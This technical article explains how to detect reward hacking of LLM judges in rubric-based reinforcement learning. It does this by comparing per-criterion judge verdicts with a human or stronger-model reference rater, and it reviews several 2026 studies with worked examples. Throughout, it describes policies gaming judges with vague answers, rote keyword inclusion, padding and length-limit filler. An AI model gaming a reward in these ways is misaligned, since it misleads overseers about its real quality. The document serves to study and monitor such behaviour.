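# Detecting reward hacking of LLM judges by comparing their per-criterion scores with human or stronger-model ratings

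## How a judge's criterion scores become a reward, and how they are checked

Reward hacking occurs when a system in training raises its score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. For language models, the score often comes from a second language model, called a judge, which checks each answer against a list of criteria. Judges make mistakes, and a model trained long enough against one judge can learn to exploit those mistakes. One way to detect this is to periodically have a person or a stronger model grade a sample of the same answers on the same criteria, and check whether the two sets of grades increasingly disagree.

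In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt and receives a numerical reward. An update then makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or running tests. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, so researchers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is often specific to one prompt. A language model called the training judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and these verdicts determine the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a strong dependence on the judge's quality as a drawback of this method.

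Rubrics can be long. The medical training set used in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 8 to 67 criteria per prompt, about 30 on average. One prompt asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It has 16 criteria. One is that the answer gives the peak age, two to three years. Another is that it contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity", which a policy could learn to include by rote. Developers appear to use such lists outside research settings too. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports document the practice only in part.

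### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of the procedure in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their policy, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, graded the answers, and the grades were used to update the policy. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, weighted by label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid.

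They also tried a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score from 1 to 10. This variant did somewhat better overall, but it produces no criterion verdicts. A criterion verdict is one rater's pass or fail on one criterion for one answer. Without these verdicts, a second rater can't confirm or dispute the judge's assessment of each criterion. Everything that follows assumes a judge that rules on each criterion separately.

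Some criteria describe faults, and these carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. A wanted property earns its weight by being present and a fault earns its weight by being absent, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Take a rubric with weights 5, 3 and −2. An answer that has the first property, lacks the second and commits the fault earns 5/10, or 0.5. Without the fault it earns 0.7.

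*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses another common formula, which subtracts the weight of each fault, divides by the sum of the positive weights only, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The same two answers then earn 0.375 and 0.625. The difference is smaller than it looks because of how the usual training algorithm treats rewards.

That algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage as the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with rewards above the mean more likely and those below it less likely.

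Before the cut-off is applied, one reward formula is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, and GRPO's standardization removes both the shift and the stretch. The two differ in effect only when faults push scores below zero, where the cut-off gives bad and very bad answers the same reward. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, a criterion on which every answer gets the same verdict doesn't favour any of them. A judge that wrongly passes all sixteen answers on a criterion therefore does no immediate harm, but one that wrongly passes only some of them raises their rewards relative to the rest.

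Criteria with negative weights describe faults, but the grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges still asks whether each criterion is met, so "met" means the answer has the fault. Before comparing two raters, an analyst has to flip the verdicts on these criteria so that a pass always counts in the answer's favor. Otherwise, the analyst will record a fault that the judge overlooked as a case of the judge being too strict.

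### Two ways to gain reward without a better answer

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. It defines hacking as an increase in bias during training while true quality stays flat or falls. This definition is fairly strict because it excludes cases where a policy gains undeserved credit while improving in other respects. A monitor should catch those cases too, preferably before the improvement stops.

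In judge-directed hacking, a model learns to write answers that the training judge passes on criteria they don't meet. Suppose someone asks why the leaves on their tomato plants are turning yellow, and one criterion is "names overwatering as a possible cause and explains how to test for it". Early in training, the model's answers tell the gardener to push a finger into the soil. Later answers say only "Watering problems are a common culprit, so check for them carefully." The judge passes this sentence even though it doesn't explain how to test for overwatering, and the model starts giving similarly vague answers to other prompts.

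Rubric-gap hacking means meeting the written criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover. Here the answer names overwatering, describes the finger test, and meets every other criterion. It then continues for two pages about plant diseases, several of which do not affect tomatoes. If no criterion covers false statements or padding, even a careful botanist using the rubric would have to give it full marks.

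Comparing criterion verdicts can reveal only the tomato answer without the test, because the second rater works from the same list as the judge and also misses whatever the list leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues ran into this problem even with a strong judge. A borderline case is what Shan and Shao call "linguistic reward hacking", in which an answer satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its intent. Whether the second rater disagrees with the judge about such an answer depends on how literally the rater reads. If both read literally, they will agree that "ligament laxity" appears in the text, and the comparison will show no disagreement.

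### The monitoring loop

A reference rater is the human, stronger model or panel that re-rates sampled answers and never supplies the reward. Like the judge, it can be wrong, but it is useful because the policy has had no opportunity to adapt to it.

Before training, researchers choose a fixed evaluation set of prompts, rubrics, and sampling settings. If the prompts changed between evaluations, a run of easy questions would look like progress. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same 300 test prompts per domain throughout, drawn from the same collections as their training prompts. Yang and colleagues used benchmarks separate from their training data, including 1,000 difficult medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Prompts similar to the training set show how the policy behaves on the kind of task it was rewarded for. Less similar prompts show whether bad behavior has spread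 to other tasks, but finding no hacking on them does not rule it out on the training prompts.

At each checkpoint (a saved state of the policy at a given training step), the policy answers the whole set again. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 training steps, and Yang and colleagues did it every 20. The interval is a compromise between checking often and limiting the cost of good ratings.

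The training judge grades these answers with the same rubric and instructions it uses during training. The reference rater then grades the same answers on the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sent the same grading prompt to the judge and to each model on a panel of three (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), so that only the model differed. Human raters should get the same prompt too, but they also should not see the judge's verdict or know which checkpoint an answer came from.

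The comparison needs a baseline from before training, because judges and reference raters disagree from the start. The over-credit share is the share of all criterion verdicts in which the training judge passes an answer and the reference rater fails it. The under-credit share is the share in which the judge fails an answer and the reference rater passes it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority verdict of their panel on answers from an untrained policy. The over-credit share was 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science, and the under-credit share was 6.8% and 4.4%, respectively. An over-credit share of about 20% in science at the start of training is therefore evidence of a lenient judge, not of reward hacking.

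For this reason Yang and colleagues interpret only how the disagreement changes over time, not its size. They argue that a constant bias shifts the judge's curve up or down but cannot make the reference score fall while the judge's score rises. The argument also holds for a more realistic bias, such as that of a judge that passes everything it should and also a fifth of what it should not. If the policy goes from meeting 30% of the criteria to meeting 60%, this judge's score rises from 0.44 to 0.68, and its excess over the true score shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08. If the policy gets worse, the excess grows, but the judge's score falls. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking on its own and much stronger evidence when the judge's score is rising. Yang and colleagues concede that the argument can fail if the reference rater's own errors change as the answers change.

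The last step is to decide whether to continue training, and the literature offers little more than judgement to guide this decision. If the judge's score and the reference score are both rising and the over-credit share is steady, training can continue. If the judge's score rises while the reference score stalls, or if over-credit grows, somebody should read the disputed passes. Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt makes this easier because it requires an explanation with every verdict. If the reference score has fallen over several checkpoints and the reading confirms that the passes are undeserved, it is sensible to stop and return to the checkpoint with the best reference score.

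Shan and Shao propose a more formal trigger. For each criterion, they would correlate the judge's current scores with its initial scores on a fixed set of answers, and call in human auditors or write a new rubric if the correlation drops far enough. They note that nobody has validated this trigger. It would detect a judge that changes during training, but if the judge is frozen, its scores on the fixed answers hardly change, however badly the policy behaves. Detecting a change in the policy requires fresh answers from it.

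### Ten criteria, worked through

Suppose a judge grades one answer on a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria and passes seven. The reference rater passes four of those seven and one that the judge failed.

| | Reference rater passes | Reference rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge passes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Training judge fails | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The judge's score is 0.7 and the reference score is 0.5. The difference, 0.2, is the judge–reference gap. The over-credit share is 3/10 and the under-credit share 1/10, and 0.3 − 0.1 is again 0.2. This is no accident of the numbers. The four criteria that both raters pass add equally to both scores and cancel in the subtraction, as do the two that both fail, so that

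$$\text{judge–reference gap} = \text{over-credit share} - \text{under-credit share}.$$

The equation also holds with unequal weights, as long as each verdict has the same weight on both sides. At step 600 of one medical run, Yang and colleagues had both raters grade 7,608 criteria. The judge passed 87.7% and the reference rater 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The judge over-credited 41.5% and under-credited 2.5%, which also differ by 39.0 points. Elsewhere in the same paper, the equation fails for a medical run with an average gap of 38.4 points and an over-credit share of 37.2%, since the under-credit share would have to be negative. The gap there probably comes from weighted scores while the share counts every criterion once, a mismatch that is easy to miss when comparing published figures.

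The gap is a net figure, so wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. If a judge wrongly passes three of ten criteria and wrongly fails three others, the gap is zero even though six of its verdicts are wrong. It is therefore useful to record the share of wrong passes and the share of wrong fails separately.

The rejected-pass rate is the share of the judge's passes that the reference rater fails. It is 3 of 7, or 43%, in the example and about 47% in the medical run of Yang and colleagues. The over-credit share combines how often the judge passes a criterion with how often the reference rater rejects those passes, while the rejected-pass rate measures only the second. If a judge goes from passing four criteria in ten to passing eight, and the reference rater rejects a quarter of the passes both times, the over-credit share doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 but the rejected-pass rate stays at 25%.

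None of these totals shows which criterion failed. In the example, every criterion is worth 0.1, whether it asks for a reminder to drink water or for the instruction to call an ambulance, so an answer that omits the ambulance can make up the lost 0.1 by mentioning water. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this kind of trade-off by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about one point from paraphrasing. After training on such a reward, one policy's answer to an emergency first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters.

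Averaging over prompts also hides the failure. An average gap of 0.2 across 300 prompts may mean that the judge is slightly too generous on all criteria, or that it is reliable on most but marks a few kinds as met almost regardless of what the answer contains. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only by looking at the verdicts on individual criteria. Since a rubric often belongs to a single prompt, they have to track each criterion across checkpoints or group similar criteria across prompts.

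## Training runs tracked with stronger judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained policies against those smaller models. During policy training, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's "gold" score rose at first and then fell.

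Researchers have since seen the same rise and fall with language models as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a judge that picked the better of two drafts. Every 10 steps, they also rated the policy with a larger judge they had trained on readers' votes. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a policy gains points by winning comparisons. In one run, the training judge's rating of the policy rose while the larger judge's rating dropped from a peak of 803 to 501 by step 460. Two 2026 studies made the same kind of comparison for policies trained on rubrics.

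### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI, for the other. The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. All other settings were the same, so any difference between the two runs in a domain comes from the judge or from chance.

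On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three-model panel on 92.1% of criteria in each domain. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its over-credit share was two to four times that of GPT-OSS-120B.

The table shows the panel's scores on 300 test prompts for the two policies trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge. It also shows both medical policies' scores on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the HealthBench responses.

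| Step | Panel, medicine, weak judge | Panel, science, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2457 | 0.3023 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 100 | 0.3316 | 0.3295 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
| 200 | 0.3647 | 0.3531 | 0.2925 | 0.3029 |
| 250 | 0.3789 | 0.3572 | 0.2907 | 0.3070 |
| 350 | 0.3792 | 0.3550 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 |
| 450 | 0.3597 | 0.3525 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

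In both domains, GPT-4o-mini scored the last checkpoint highest, while the panel scored one from the middle of training highest. Under the strong judge, the two scores peaked close together near the end of training.

The panel's score fell only slightly, though, by about two points in medicine and half a point in science. With 300 prompts, the science drop is hard to distinguish from a plateau. On this evidence, the main effect of the weak judge was to waste a good part of the training.

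HealthBench gives somewhat better evidence of a decline. The weak-judge policy peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain since the start, but the figure calculated from their scores is 19%. All four scores from step 300 onward are below those at steps 200 and 250, so a single low score at the final checkpoint can't explain the drop. The strong-judge policy kept 97% of its gain. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are both OpenAI models and may be lenient in similar ways, but this would be more likely to hide a decline than create one.

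After 50 steps the two medical policies had nearly equal scores, 0.2445 and 0.2447. The weak judge apparently did no harm while easy improvements remained.

### The exploitation rate

Average scores don't reveal whether the policy earned its latest passes. To find out, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the judge has just started to pass, and ask how many of those passes the panel rejects. This is the exploitation rate. It needs three yes-or-no indicators for each criterion $k$ of each prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$:

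- $V_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion now.
- $V_{i,k}^{(t-1)}$ is 1 if the training judge passed it at the previous checkpoint.
- $J_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel members fail it now.

With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight, the rate is

$$E^{(t)} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,V_{i,k}^{(t)}\,\bigl(1-V_{i,k}^{(t-1)}\bigr)\,J_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,V_{i,k}^{(t)}\,\bigl(1-V_{i,k}^{(t-1)}\bigr)}.$$

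The denominator adds up the weight of all newly passed criteria. The numerator keeps only the part that the whole panel rejects. Suppose one answer has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | fail | pass | all three fail it |
| B | 3 | fail | pass | all three pass it |
| C | 2 | fail | pass | two of three fail it |
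| D | 4 | pass | pass | all three fail it |
| E | 1 | pass | fail | all three pass it |

Criteria A, B and C are newly passed and have a combined weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only A, which has a weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%. If a majority were enough, C would also count and the rate would be 70%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the estimate more cautious, though probably only slightly, since each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

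D is also an undeserved pass, but it doesn't count because the judge had already passed it at step 100. The rate measures what the policy has gained since the last checkpoint, so it is a poor measure of how many undeserved passes there are in total. A policy with a constant rate of 20% can keep accumulating them.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So by the end of the medical run, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited weight. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed within 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

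Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the exploitation rate still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as in the original run.

The 32-billion-parameter run also shows that the exploitation rate can rise without the reference score falling. The panel's score for that policy was highest at step 400, the run's final checkpoint, so the policy was still improving overall even as a growing share of its new credit was undeserved. Stopping training because of the exploitation rate alone would have given up real progress, but someone who waited for the panel's score to fall would have had no warning of the exploitation.

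### New passes and random flips

Counting only new passes is a problem because the policy writes a fresh answer at every checkpoint, so a criterion can go from fail to pass by luck. If the policy has stopped learning and the judge passes a criterion with probability $p$ each time, the criterion counts as newly passed with probability $p(1-p)$, the chance of a fail followed by a pass. This is about 5% for a criterion that passes 95% of the time and 25% for one that passes half the time.

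The exploitation rate therefore depends mostly on doubtful criteria and little on those the policy reliably meets, so it can rise when nothing is getting worse. Suppose, with equal weights, that a policy truly meets 100 criteria and the judge passes each of them 95% of the time. On another 100, its answers are too vague to deserve credit, but the judge passes them half the time. Between two early checkpoints, the policy also learns to meet 50 more criteria, and it keeps meeting them from then on. The new passes are those 50 plus the verdicts that flip from fail to pass by chance, about 5 among the first 100 criteria and 25 among the vague ones. The panel rejects the 25, so the rate is 31%.

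The policy then stops learning. The 50 real gains no longer count as new passes, so only the flips do, and 25 of about 30 flips are undeserved. The exploitation rate is now 84%, although the policy fools the judge exactly as often as before. The rejected-pass rate, which covers all passes, stays at 26%.

The strong-judge runs give some evidence that slower learning and random flips alone don't explain the rise from 39% to 65%. Their policies also wrote fresh answers at each checkpoint, and their learning also slowed, with the HealthBench score barely moving after step 300. If these factors were enough to push the rate up, it should have risen in those runs too, but it didn't.

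But the strong judge makes fewer mistakes, so fewer of its lucky passes are undeserved. If the panel rejects lucky passes about as often as real gains under the strong judge, but much more often under the weak one, flips would produce a flat line in the strong judge's run and a rising line in the weak judge's run. This combination is fairly specific but not far-fetched, since a lenient judge is probably most erratic on vague answers.

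The exploitation rate started well above the share of passes that the panel rejected before training in science, but close to it in medicine. Before training, the panel's score in science was 0.30, and GPT-4o-mini's over-credit and under-credit shares were 19.8% and 4.4%. These figures imply that GPT-4o-mini passed roughly 46% of criteria and that the panel rejected about 43% of those passes. The exploitation rate started 20 points higher, at 63%. This may be because new passes include more doubtful criteria, or because the policy found undeserved passes within the first few steps. In medicine, the same calculation gives 37%, and the exploitation rate started at 39%. Both calculations are rough because they combine weighted and unweighted figures from different prompts.

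To check this directly, an analyst could sample two answers to each prompt from the same checkpoint, treat one set as the earlier checkpoint's, and compute the exploitation rate between them. Any exploitation in this comparison must come from flips, and the analyst can compare its rate with the rate between different checkpoints.

The scores give better evidence that exploitation grew, because they cover every criterion, not just the new passes. Late in training in the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score fell while the judge's score kept rising to its maximum. The gap between judge and reference widened, so wrong passes must have increased relative to wrong fails. Flips may well have exaggerated the rise in the exploitation rate, but they can't explain the wider gap.

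### Prompts from outside the training set

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by counting wrong passes among all criteria. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, also graded the answers that GPT-4o-mini graded.

Their test prompts came from other benchmarks. The medical prompts were the 1,000 conversations in the hard part of HealthBench, and the science prompts were 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about research. RubricHub's science prompts also derive from ResearchQA, so the 368 questions were new to the policy but similar to ones it had trained on. Their rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

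In the medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. Most of the widening came from GPT-4o-mini giving higher scores, since the reference score fell only about three points. On the training prompts, GPT-4o-mini was by then awarding 98% of the available reward.

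(The two raters' pass rates at step 600 of this run, 87.7% and 48.7%, are higher than these scores, probably because they leave out criteria that describe faults.)

The same decline appeared at every model size in both domains. The table compares each run's best reference score with its average over steps 400 to 600. It also gives that late average for runs that left about half of the criteria out of the reward at each step, a remedy that the next part explains.

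| Policy size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Medicine, late average with dropout | Science, peak | Science, late average | Science, late average with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 and 23.1 (two runs) | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The medical falls of three to five points are probably slightly exaggerated, because each is measured from the highest of about 30 noisy measurements. That peak would lie above the later average even if the policy had only levelled off. The science falls of 16 to 22 points are far too large to be explained by this effect.

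In the largest science run, the reference score had dropped 21.5 points by step 600, to about 46%. By then every answer hit the length limit. The answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, but GPT-4o-mini still passed 89.5% of the criteria. Some criteria may have failed only because the answer ended before addressing them. Training still caused this damage, but measuring answer lengths would have revealed it without a reference rater. The medical decline is less dramatic and probably more typical of what a monitor has to find.

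The unfamiliar prompts may not explain why the decline was steeper in Yang and colleagues' study than in that of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose science policy lost half a point. Yang and colleagues write that the damage is largest on unfamiliar prompts, but their reference judge graded only those prompts, so they had no scores on familiar ones to compare. The two studies also used different policies, learning rates and reference raters, and any of these could have made the decline steeper.

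### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can settle into a shortcut because the same criteria earn a reward at every step. If "well organized" is on most rubrics, a habit of opening with a tidy list raises the reward on most prompts. Yang and colleagues therefore tried rubric dropout, which removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria at every step before computing the reward. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so comparing them stays fair. GPT-4o-mini still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

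On average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favors. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer $i$, minus the average verdict in its group. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is $u_i = \sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead $\tilde{u}_i$ on the remaining criteria has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde{u}_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

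Dropout shrinks all leads by the same factor, which GRPO's standardization largely cancels, but it also changes the noise. Suppose two answers both lead by 4 points, the first from a single criterion of weight 4 and the second from four criteria of weight 1, with $\delta = 1$ for each. If half the criteria drop out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies only one criterion thus gets a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation and don't claim to have shown that it is why dropout works.

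For the largest model, dropping half the criteria raised the late reference score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The peaks hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. The science policy still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600. When Yang and colleagues continued these runs for two full passes through the training data, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead.

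The science runs show that the training judge's score is unreliable for choosing between such policies, since it was higher for the worse one. At step 600, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 89.5% of criteria for the policy without dropout and 88.3% for the policy with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively.

How much of the gain is due to dropout is less certain, because the one condition they ran twice gave different results. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, which is about the same as the 23.2 it averaged without dropout. The paper's main results use the better run and report a gain of 3.0 points, the largest in medicine and the basis for the abstract's claim of up to 3%.

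Two runs are too few to estimate how much results vary, but their 3.1-point spread is larger than every other medical gain in the main results. It also casts doubt on some smaller comparisons. POW3R, a method that gives extra weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, scored 1.2 points below ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that reweighting is worse than not reweighting, but one run is not enough to support that.

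They also tested a variant that drops similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of domain and model size. The 2.8-point gain is for the medical policy they trained twice, and it is measured against the weaker ordinary run. The earlier run of the variant scored 1.1 points below the stronger ordinary run. The variant did better in the other five comparisons, so it may well help, but probably by less than 2.8 points.

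### One run per condition

With that exception, both studies used one training run per condition. Mahmoud and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the 300 test prompts, so the intervals reflect how the result might change with other prompts, but not how it might change if the same training were repeated with different random choices.

This is less of a concern for the weak judge. The exploitation rate rose by a similar amount at three policy sizes, and Yang and colleagues saw the reference score fall in all six of their runs without dropout. These runs aren't exact repeats, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent results.

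There are only two flat lines under the strong judge, one per domain, and evidence from mathematics suggests that strong judges give the least predictable results. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems, with a judge that saw each solution and marked the final answer as correct or incorrect. The judge gave this single verdict without a rubric, but it could be checked against the known correct answer, which the policies had no way to influence.

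With a three-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Wang repeated most conditions four times and recorded the step at which the judge began to accept half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. With the smaller policy and this judge, that happened at steps 21, 23, 27 and 34. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, the strongest in the main experiments, the larger policy reached that point at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs and not at all in the fourth, which lasted at least 150 steps. The smaller policy reached it in only one of four runs, at step 119. One of the other three runs lasted 250 steps.

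A single run with a strong judge could therefore look free of reward hacking throughout, even if another run of the same training would not. Exploitation rates stayed flat for two policies over about 475 steps, but this does not prove that GPT-OSS-120B is safe to train against.

The two rubric studies also share an author, a source of rubrics (RubricHub) and a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini), and both trained Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini is an old and inexpensive model, and its weaknesses may have shaped both sets of curves. Repeating the runs with a different weak judge and rubrics from another source would be a better test of how general the decline is than another run of the same design.

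## Which patterns across criteria point to exploitation

The gap between a judge's scores and a reference rater's can grow for reasons other than reward hacking. For example, the judge may be worse at grading long answers, or the reference rater may miss an improvement that the judge notices. The table lists the patterns a monitor is likely to find, with explanations for each that don't involve reward hacking.

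| Pattern | How exploitation could cause it | Innocent explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | Undeserved passes increase while quality also improves | The judge is lenient or the reference rater strict, and quality isn't changing | Whether quality changed while the gap did not |
| Both scores rise, the judge's faster | The policy improves and also picks up undeserved passes | The reference rater is less sensitive to the improvement | The reference rater's accuracy on answers of known quality |
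| Reference score flat, judge's score rising | Most of the new passes are undeserved | Gains on criteria the judge grades well offset losses on criteria it grades badly, or there are too few ratings to show a small rise | Both scores, criterion by criterion |
| Scores move in opposite directions | Answers get worse in ways the judge misses | The raters are accurate on different criteria, or the reference rater gets stricter as answers get longer | The disputed passes, read by a person |
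| One group of criteria separates, the rest agree | The policy has found a shortcut for that kind of criterion | The raters interpret that kind of wording differently | Whether they already disagreed on this group before training |
| Disagreement grows equally in both directions | Undeserved passes on some criteria match undue strictness on others | The criteria are vague, or the answers have become harder to grade | Wrong passes and wrong fails, by group |

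### A judge whose errors never change

Testing Yang and colleagues' claim that a fixed bias cannot create divergence requires a definition of fixed bias. For pass-or-fail verdicts, two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it fails. If an answer truly meets a share $\theta$ of its criteria, the judge rightly passes sensitivity × $\theta$ of them and wrongly passes (1 − specificity) × (1 − $\theta$). Adding the two gives the pass rate

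$$p = (1-\text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,\theta.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this relation to correct judges' scores in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the judge's pass rate is 0.20 + 0.75$\theta$, where $\theta$ is the true rate. If the true rate rises from 30% to 50%, the judge's score rises from 42.5% to 57.5%, so its overestimate shrinks from 12.5 to 7.5 points. The overestimate disappears at a true rate of 80%, and above that the judge underestimates the rate.

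The multiplier of $\theta$, here 0.75, is the judge's slope. It is positive for any judge that does better than chance and reaches 1 only for a perfect one. If a judge's errors are fixed, its score therefore moves in the same direction as true quality, but less far. This supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion, although the bias is not the constant they describe. If the reference rater is accurate, a gap that widens while true quality rises must have a cause other than fixed errors.

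It also means that a constant gap can hide a rise in the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly passes. Suppose the true rate rises from 30% to 50% and the gap stays at 12.5 points. The judge must then be passing 62.5% of criteria. If its sensitivity is still 0.95, it now wrongly passes 30% of unmet criteria, up from 20%.

A rough calculation shows that fixed judge errors can't explain the results of the science run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini. The judge's error shares and the panel's score on the untrained policy's answers imply that the judge's score should rise about 0.57 points for each point the panel's score rises. The panel's score later rose by at most 5.5 points, so the judge's should have risen by about 3. Instead, it rose much more than the panel's. The calculation mixes weighted and unweighted figures, but they would have to be badly off to reverse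 the result.

If the reference rater's errors also stay fixed, its score changes linearly with true quality, with its own slope, and the gap changes with the difference between the two slopes. Suppose the judge's slope is 0.9 and the reference rater's is 0.7. A true improvement of 20 points then raises the judge's score by 18 points and the reference rater's by 14. Both scores rise, but the gap widens by 4 points without any exploitation.

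### Error rates that depend on who wrote the answer

A judge's error rates can differ between answers even when nobody has trained a model against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Fiedler measured the slope (Youden's J) separately for each model's answers.

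| Subject | Judge | Slope on Gemma's answers | Slope on Qwen's answers | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.253 to 0.016 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.140 to 0.082 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.456 to −0.125 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.505 to −0.190 |

In biology, Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did much better with Qwen's. This difference matters when an analyst corrects both models' scores using error rates measured on only one of them. Fiedler found that this correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction in the worse of the two subjects.

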